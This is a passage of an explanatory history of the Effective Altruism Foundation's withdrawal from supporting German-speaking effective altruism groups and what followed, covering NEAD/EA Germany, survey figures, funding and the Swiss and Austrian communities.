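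**The claim that others could take over** was only partly true. CEA was expanding. The Local Effective Altruism Network reported that CEA now offered community-building grants of $5,000 to $100,000, held retreats for organisers, and was increasing its groups team from one person to three. A grant could pay an organiser who lived in the region and spoke German, and by 2019 one did in Berlin.

But LEAN, one of the organisations that were supposed to take over from EAF, was also withdrawing from direct support of local groups to concentrate on research and technology. Like EAF, it cited CEA's growth, and it transferred its personal support for organisers to CEA. Two of the three organisations that had shared the work in the German-speaking area were therefore relying on the third. CEA's three-person team served groups worldwide, while EAF had about as many community staff for essentially three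 countries, although they also handled conferences, coaching and the media.

EAF also had reason to know that the groups were fragile. A 2017 LEAN survey of local groups worldwide found that they typically had ten members and were less than two years old. Of the organisers, 34% thought their group would probably not survive if they stepped down, and many wanted more personal guidance. Volunteers like these could keep their own groups going for a while, but they would have struggled to replace the organisation that advised them. CEA could supply money and general advice from Britain, but nobody had yet agreed to coordinate the groups in Germany.

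### Coaching and the supply of researchers

Outreach could also have served EAF's research. FRI needed researchers and donors, and people had to discover effective altruism before they could become either. Gloor had come to FRI from the Zurich student group, and most of EAF's first employees had started as volunteers. An organisation that depended on a handful of donors also had reason to want more people to know about it. By giving up outreach, EAF risked cutting off its future supply of staff and money.

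EAF's partial answer was to keep coaching. Before the end of 2018, Torges and Vollmer reported more than 80 sessions that year on choosing between causes and on careers in reducing s-risks. In a preliminary evaluation, EAF judged the resulting changes in career plans to be worth at least as much to it as $400,000 in donations, or around $5,000 a session. EAF reported advising 13 people on s-risk careers in 2019, but that figure counts people rather than sessions, so the two years can't be compared directly.

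If the $400,000 estimate was right, coaching alone was worth more than the whole Community budget for 2018. But the estimate was based on what people planned to do, and plans made after an encouraging conversation often change. EAF also had an interest in the result. It had intended to have outsiders check the estimate, but Torges and Vollmer did not say whether this happened. The estimate is better evidence that EAF valued coaching highly than that coaching did that much good.

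Coaching can help a student who already cares about s-risks to choose a doctorate, but someone has to interest the student in s-risks first. EAF could leave this to others more easily than a national association could, because its researchers worked in English and it could recruit them anywhere. FRI's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), recruited this way in 2020 through a three-month summer research fellowship. In a review posted with the forum question *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding*, CLR reported 67 applications and 11 offers, which led directly to at least four hires and two grants. It also said that its community-building had been important for finding staff. The research still required recruiters, but they could look for specialists internationally without running a network of German-speaking groups.

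### A new name

EAF had chosen its name to coordinate effective altruists in the German-speaking area. Once it stopped doing so, the name no longer described its work, and people could easily confuse EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism, especially after EAF moved to London. In March 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) explained that the organisation was dropping the EAF brand and renaming the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) the Center on Long-Term Risk. It found FRI's old name too grandiose for a small group that also made grants and gave career advice.

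Staff and other members of the community had collected more than 600 ideas for the new name. They avoided the word "suffering" because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. The legal bodies in Switzerland and Germany kept the name EAF, and CLR later became an independent organisation.

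## What happened to the community after EAF withdrew?

EAF stopped supporting the German groups at the start of 2019, and for most of that year nobody coordinated them nationally. The groups kept meeting, but without an organisation that knew them all and could bring them together. That summer seven local organisers, among them Alexander Herwix from Cologne, wrote that no professional organisation supported groups across Germany, whereas the Netherlands, France and Norway all had national associations.

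### Why CEA could not easily fill the gap

CEA had money for local groups but no easy way to get it to them. A group had to be a legal entity to open a bank account, and few volunteers had time to set one up. CEA therefore paid individual organisers. This worked for reimbursing the expenses of small events, but there was no established way to handle larger sums, and a group whose money was in one person's account was in trouble when that person moved away. The organisers thought CEA was badly placed to solve this, because learning how each group ran from day to day would have cost it far too much.

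They proposed a German association with a bank account all the groups could use, a shared website and regular retreats. Their plan appeared on 3 July 2019, according to the EA Forum's index of posts, *Effective Altruism in German*. Tobias Pulver, who had discussed the idea with them earlier that year, particularly liked the retreats, the support for new groups and the prospect of tax-exempt status.

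EAF had arranged for CEA and the local groups to take over its community work, but neither was set up to coordinate a whole country. In August, EAF realised that it could have done more to ensure a smooth handover of national coordination. The organisers' plan, published only weeks before, may well have prompted this realisation. In the second half of the year, EAF put more resources into the handover, though it didn't say how many, and changed its general approach to handing over projects.

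This gap is the clearest harm from EAF's withdrawal, because EAF and the organisers described it in much the same way. But the organisers also said that German groups already wanted closer coordination, and that EAF's departure would increase the demand. They might have founded some kind of network even if EAF had stayed.

### The founding of NEAD

Organisers from across Germany founded the Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland (NEAD) on 5 October 2019, at a retreat in Cologne. NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* presented the network as a way to fill the gap EAF had left and to give the German community "a shared voice".

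Members ran the association, but only some could vote. To become a "cooperative member", a person had two conversations of 20 to 30 minutes with experienced members, who checked that the applicant shared the movement's basic principles and wanted to be seriously involved. Cooperative members could join the work and comment on decisions. Only "coordinators", who committed to specific tasks and had those commitments reviewed at least once a year, could veto decisions or vote in the general assembly.

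Under the more open July plan, any community builder who passed a review by three existing members would have had a say in governing the association, and the assembly would have elected the board every year after hearing its plans and predictions. The final version gave control to the people doing the work. That made sense for an association run by volunteers, but it left busy organisers without a vote in the body meant to represent them.

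NEAD first held retreats, co-working events and a workshop on applied rationality, started a blog, and listed groups and events on a new website. It also looked for newcomers at other people's events. The 36C3 Wiki's *Assembly:Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland* lists an introductory session at the December 2019 Chaos Communication Congress, a large hackers' conference.

Nearly everyone on the team of nine had another job or was studying. They included a paediatrician, an astrophysicist and several software developers. The exception was Manuel Allgaier, whom CEA paid to organise the Berlin group.

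Between February and May 2020, NEAD interviewed the coordinators of every German group it knew of. Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn counted 25 active groups, most with five to ten active members. About six groups doubted that they would last much longer, mostly because they had lost their most active members, usually to jobs. At least one other group had broken up over an internal conflict, and the pandemic was making it harder for groups to meet.

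All of these problems can be explained without EAF's withdrawal. Most of the groups dated from 2017 or 2018, so many of their founders would have been finishing their studies by 2020 anyway. The withdrawal probably mattered more for what the groups said they needed most, which was contact with one another and some overall structure. Only about half were in touch with CEA or NEAD. NEAD wanted to help, but Ilin and colleagues admitted that it had too few volunteers who could spare 20 hours a month.

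### EAF leaves Berlin

EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in 2019. It expected to find and keep staff more easily there, and wanted to work with researchers in London and Oxford. The team of six took offices in Primrose Hill. The move was expensive because EAF had used free office space before, and the cost of living in London was much higher.

Some people opposed the move and complained that EAF had not thought it through. EAF acknowledged that it had been careless in how it told some of them, and spent time explaining its reasons. It didn't say who had complained or whether they belonged to the German community.

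The reasons were good ones for a research group with few colleagues in Berlin, but the German community lost a group of experienced people just as volunteers were trying to replace EAF's support. Such losses were a recurring problem. In its strategy for 2023, EAD (formerly NEAD) listed the attraction of places such as Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area for senior German members among the threats to a lasting community.

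### How many people was Germany missing?

The organisers behind NEAD believed that Germany had far fewer effective altruists than it could have. In the international 2018 EA Survey, 185 respondents lived in Germany, or about 2.2 per million in a population of 83 million, which the organisers rounded to 2. Britain and Norway, which they considered comparable, had about 6 per million. If Germany reached the same rate, its number would triple, adding about 370 people.

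The rounding made the gap look bigger than it was. At six respondents per million people, Germany would have had 498 respondents, 313 more than it did.

The survey data were a bigger problem. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* warns that its respondents, 2,607 of whom gave valid answers, were not a random sample of the movement. The number from any country therefore depends partly on how many people hear about the survey and fill it in. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that almost 60% of the German respondents belonged to a local group, so the German total could rise or fall with the number of organisers who passed on the link. Small countries are even less reliable as a benchmark. Norway has a little over five million people, so its rate of 6 per million represented only about 30 respondents, and ten more or fewer would have changed the rate by a third.

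Britain was also a doubtful benchmark because the survey recorded where people lived, and many of the movement's organisations are in London and Oxford. In 2024, when the researchers first looked at countries of origin, about 34% of respondents living in Britain came from abroad. An EAF employee who moved from Berlin to London would have lowered the German figure and raised the British one without changing how many Germans the movement had persuaded.

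Germany's share of respondents is somewhat more useful because it can be compared over time. The 185 respondents from Germany in 2018 were about 7% of valid respondents. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* again put Germany at 7%, third after the United States and Britain, and in 2024 it was still third with 7.0%. Britain's share fell from about 16% in 2018 to 13.5% in 2024, so the gap between the two countries narrowed even though Germany's share did not grow.

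Germany's steady share is evidence against a collapse after EAF left, but it can't show that the community grew, or whether it would have done better with EAF's support. A reader of the 2024 results calculated that about 40% fewer people had answered the survey than in 2022, so a steady 7% share means fewer respondents from Germany.

### From NEAD to EA Germany

NEAD still exists. In 2022 it changed its name to Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland (EAD), and in English it calls itself EA Germany.

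NEAD took three years to become the national organisation its founders had wanted. From 2020 to 2022, CEA paid one person to build the community nationally, independently of NEAD. Meanwhile Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that collects donations for effective charities, ran the website effektiveraltruismus.de, which EAF had launched in 2017. Work that EAF had done as a single organisation was now split between three parties. EAD later said these "double structures" had caused confusion.

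In late 2021, NEAD began to solve the bank account problem by receiving grants and paying bills for local groups. It also became the legal employer of people in Germany who lived on grants from funders abroad. An organiser in Ulm told EA Germany that his group no longer had to maintain its own account or tie its grants to private accounts, which left more time for events.

A new board, elected in May 2022, applied to CEA for money to hire staff. Sarah Tegeler and Patrick Gruban started as co-directors that autumn, almost four years after EAF announced its withdrawal. The association also took over the website from Effektiv Spenden.

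| Year | Active groups in Germany | People active in them | Paid staff of the association |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2020 | 25 | about 150 | none |
| Late 2022 | 25 | not counted | two co-directors and a part-time operations associate |
| 2024 | 29 | more than 300 | four people, equal to 2.7 full-time posts |

The number of active people seems to have doubled between 2020 and 2024, but the two counts may not have used the same standard. In 2020, NEAD counted roughly 300 members, of whom about 150 were active. That count also took place partly in the early months of the pandemic. The number of groups is easier to compare, and it grew only slightly. EAF's 2017 figure of 32 groups isn't comparable because it included Switzerland and Austria.

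**The Berlin conference** returned in September 2022, five years after EAF had last held it. More than 400 people came from Germany alone, compared with 350 participants in total in 2017. EAF's withdrawal explains only part of the break. EAF held no conference in 2018, before it withdrew, and the one a new team planned for 2020 moved online because of the pandemic. The conference has grown since 2022. About 500 people attended in 2024, more than 500 had registered for October 2025 before applications closed, and *EAGxBerlin 2026* forecast more than 600 for November 2026.

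**Funding** has been less secure. In 2024, EA Germany expected to spend around €360,000 on its core work, excluding the conference and the services for grant recipients. That was more than EAF had budgeted for its community work in all three countries in 2018. Most of the money came from CEA and from Open Philanthropy, the large funder that had supported EAF's research, whose grant arrived through Effektiv Spenden. EA Germany had no reserves if CEA didn't renew its grant from March 2025, and a partial cut could have left it up to €74,000 short. It had already reduced its staff from four full-time posts in 2023, partly because of limited funding and partly because it couldn't find the right person for communications. EAF had also depended on a handful of donors, but it had more than a year's spending in reserve.

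### A second handover to CEA

In April 2025, EA Germany made a decision much like EAF's in 2018. It announced that it would hand most of its support for local groups to CEA and focus on a smaller number of committed people instead of trying to build a large community (EA Germany, 2025).

Organisers had been using its services less. Its last retreat for them drew about 20 applications and 16 participants, while earlier ones had attracted 20 to 30 people. Attendance at its monthly calls had fallen from about 15 to fewer than ten. Most of those who still came were experienced, and staff who phoned groups without a particular problem found they had little to offer them. This suggests that groups needed less regular national support in 2025 than in 2020, at least among those that had survived. But the groups most in need of help may have been the ones that didn't come.

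CEA's support again did not fully suit the German groups, most of which mix students with other residents. A reader pointed out that CEA's mentoring programme seemed to be only for university groups. The association confirmed that the programme focused on universities, though CEA had tried one round with city groups, and promised individual calls to any group that wasn't eligible. Unlike EAF, the association was staying in the country as a first point of contact, so those groups would still have someone to ask.

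The association also had trouble finding new people. Fewer people had applied to its introductory courses over the previous year, and it hoped to attract more with a weekend seminar for scholarship holders, modelled on earlier successes. Gruban had left by then, and Tegeler later handed over to Niels Doehring, a neuroscientist who had organised the 2025 conference. In *Meet EA Germany's new Director Niels Doehring*, Doehring and Milli promised more in-person events in Berlin.

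### Switzerland and Austria

Switzerland had independent organisations before EAF withdrew. Local effective altruists founded EA Geneva in October 2015 and EA Zurich in 2016. EA Geneva shared some history with EAF but soon became a separate project. The two associations later merged into today's EA Switzerland. EAF's withdrawal probably did less damage in Switzerland because people there already had other groups to join.

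The Swiss community has changed a lot since the student meetups of 2014. In its strategy for 2024, EA Switzerland estimated that more than 80% of its members were "internationals" and described them as mainly professionals. Its two organisers worked from Geneva and Zurich. In the 2024 EA Survey, 62% of respondents in Switzerland had come from another country, most often Germany. This is lower than EA Switzerland's estimate but still suggests an unusually mobile community.

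EAF had invested in German articles, slides and talks because it assumed that language was a barrier. That assumption still makes sense for German schools and newspapers, but much less for a community of foreign engineers and university researchers in Geneva or Lausanne. EA Switzerland found that its members spoke English well enough to take part in the international movement. EAF's early work is still partly visible in where the local groups are. EA Switzerland lists active groups in Basel, Bern, Geneva, Lausanne and Zurich. Of the four towns that had student groups in EAF's early days, all but St. Gallen still have one.

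EA Switzerland devotes about 60% of its efforts to general effective altruism and the rest to particular causes such as AI safety. It has publicly asked how much its funders should influence this split. It says that 80–90% of the money in the two main programmes that fund community-building came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned with global catastrophes. In 2018, EAF could decide for itself to prioritise AI research. Its successors face a similar choice, but they depend on outside funders who have already decided which causes to prioritise.

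Austria is the least clear case. The Effective Altruism Foundation says that CEA and the German network, NEAD, now carry out all outreach in the German-speaking area, and it names no Austrian successor. NEAD was founded for Germany, so Austrian groups that wanted help in 2019 would have had to rely mainly on CEA and on each other. By 2025 Austria had a national organisation, EA Austria, and EA Germany planned to talk to it and EA Switzerland every quarter to avoid duplicating work. EAF had treated the three countries as one region. Each now has its own organisation, although they still share some events. In *EAGx Berlin 2026*, for example, EA Switzerland invited Swiss members to travel to the Berlin conference together.

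### The donation service and the end of EAF

EAF kept running its tax-deductible donation service for almost three years after it gave up community-building. Tax rules often prevent donors from deducting gifts to foreign charities, so EAF took donations from people in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands and passed them on to effective charities, most of them in the United States. It raised over €19 million this way between 2014 and late 2021.

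In 2018 the service passed on about $2.5 million, but EAF estimated that donors would have given all but $400,000 of this anyway. After subtracting its expenses and the value of its staff's time, EAF put the net benefit at $57,851, not counting any benefit from drawing donors into the movement. By the end of 2019 EAF was looking for someone to take over the service, because the work didn't serve its main goals.

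EAF named no successor in its own account of the service, but Effektiv Spenden is the most likely one in Germany. It was already working with NEAD in 2019, and it came to run EAF's old website, through which EAF had also collected donations. In 2021 alone it raised €18.86 million, according to EAD, almost as much as EAF's service had raised in seven years. German donors therefore had a well-established alternative before EAF closed its service.

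The Center on Long-Term Risk also became independent in late 2021, which left EAF with little to do except collect donations for the Center and a few other causes. The Effective Altruism Foundation in Basel has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, with Daniel Kestenholz as liquidator. Its German sister association of the same name has been inactive since 2025. Neither organisation gave a reason. The local groups did not need to find new support this time, because EAF had stopped working with them six years earlier.
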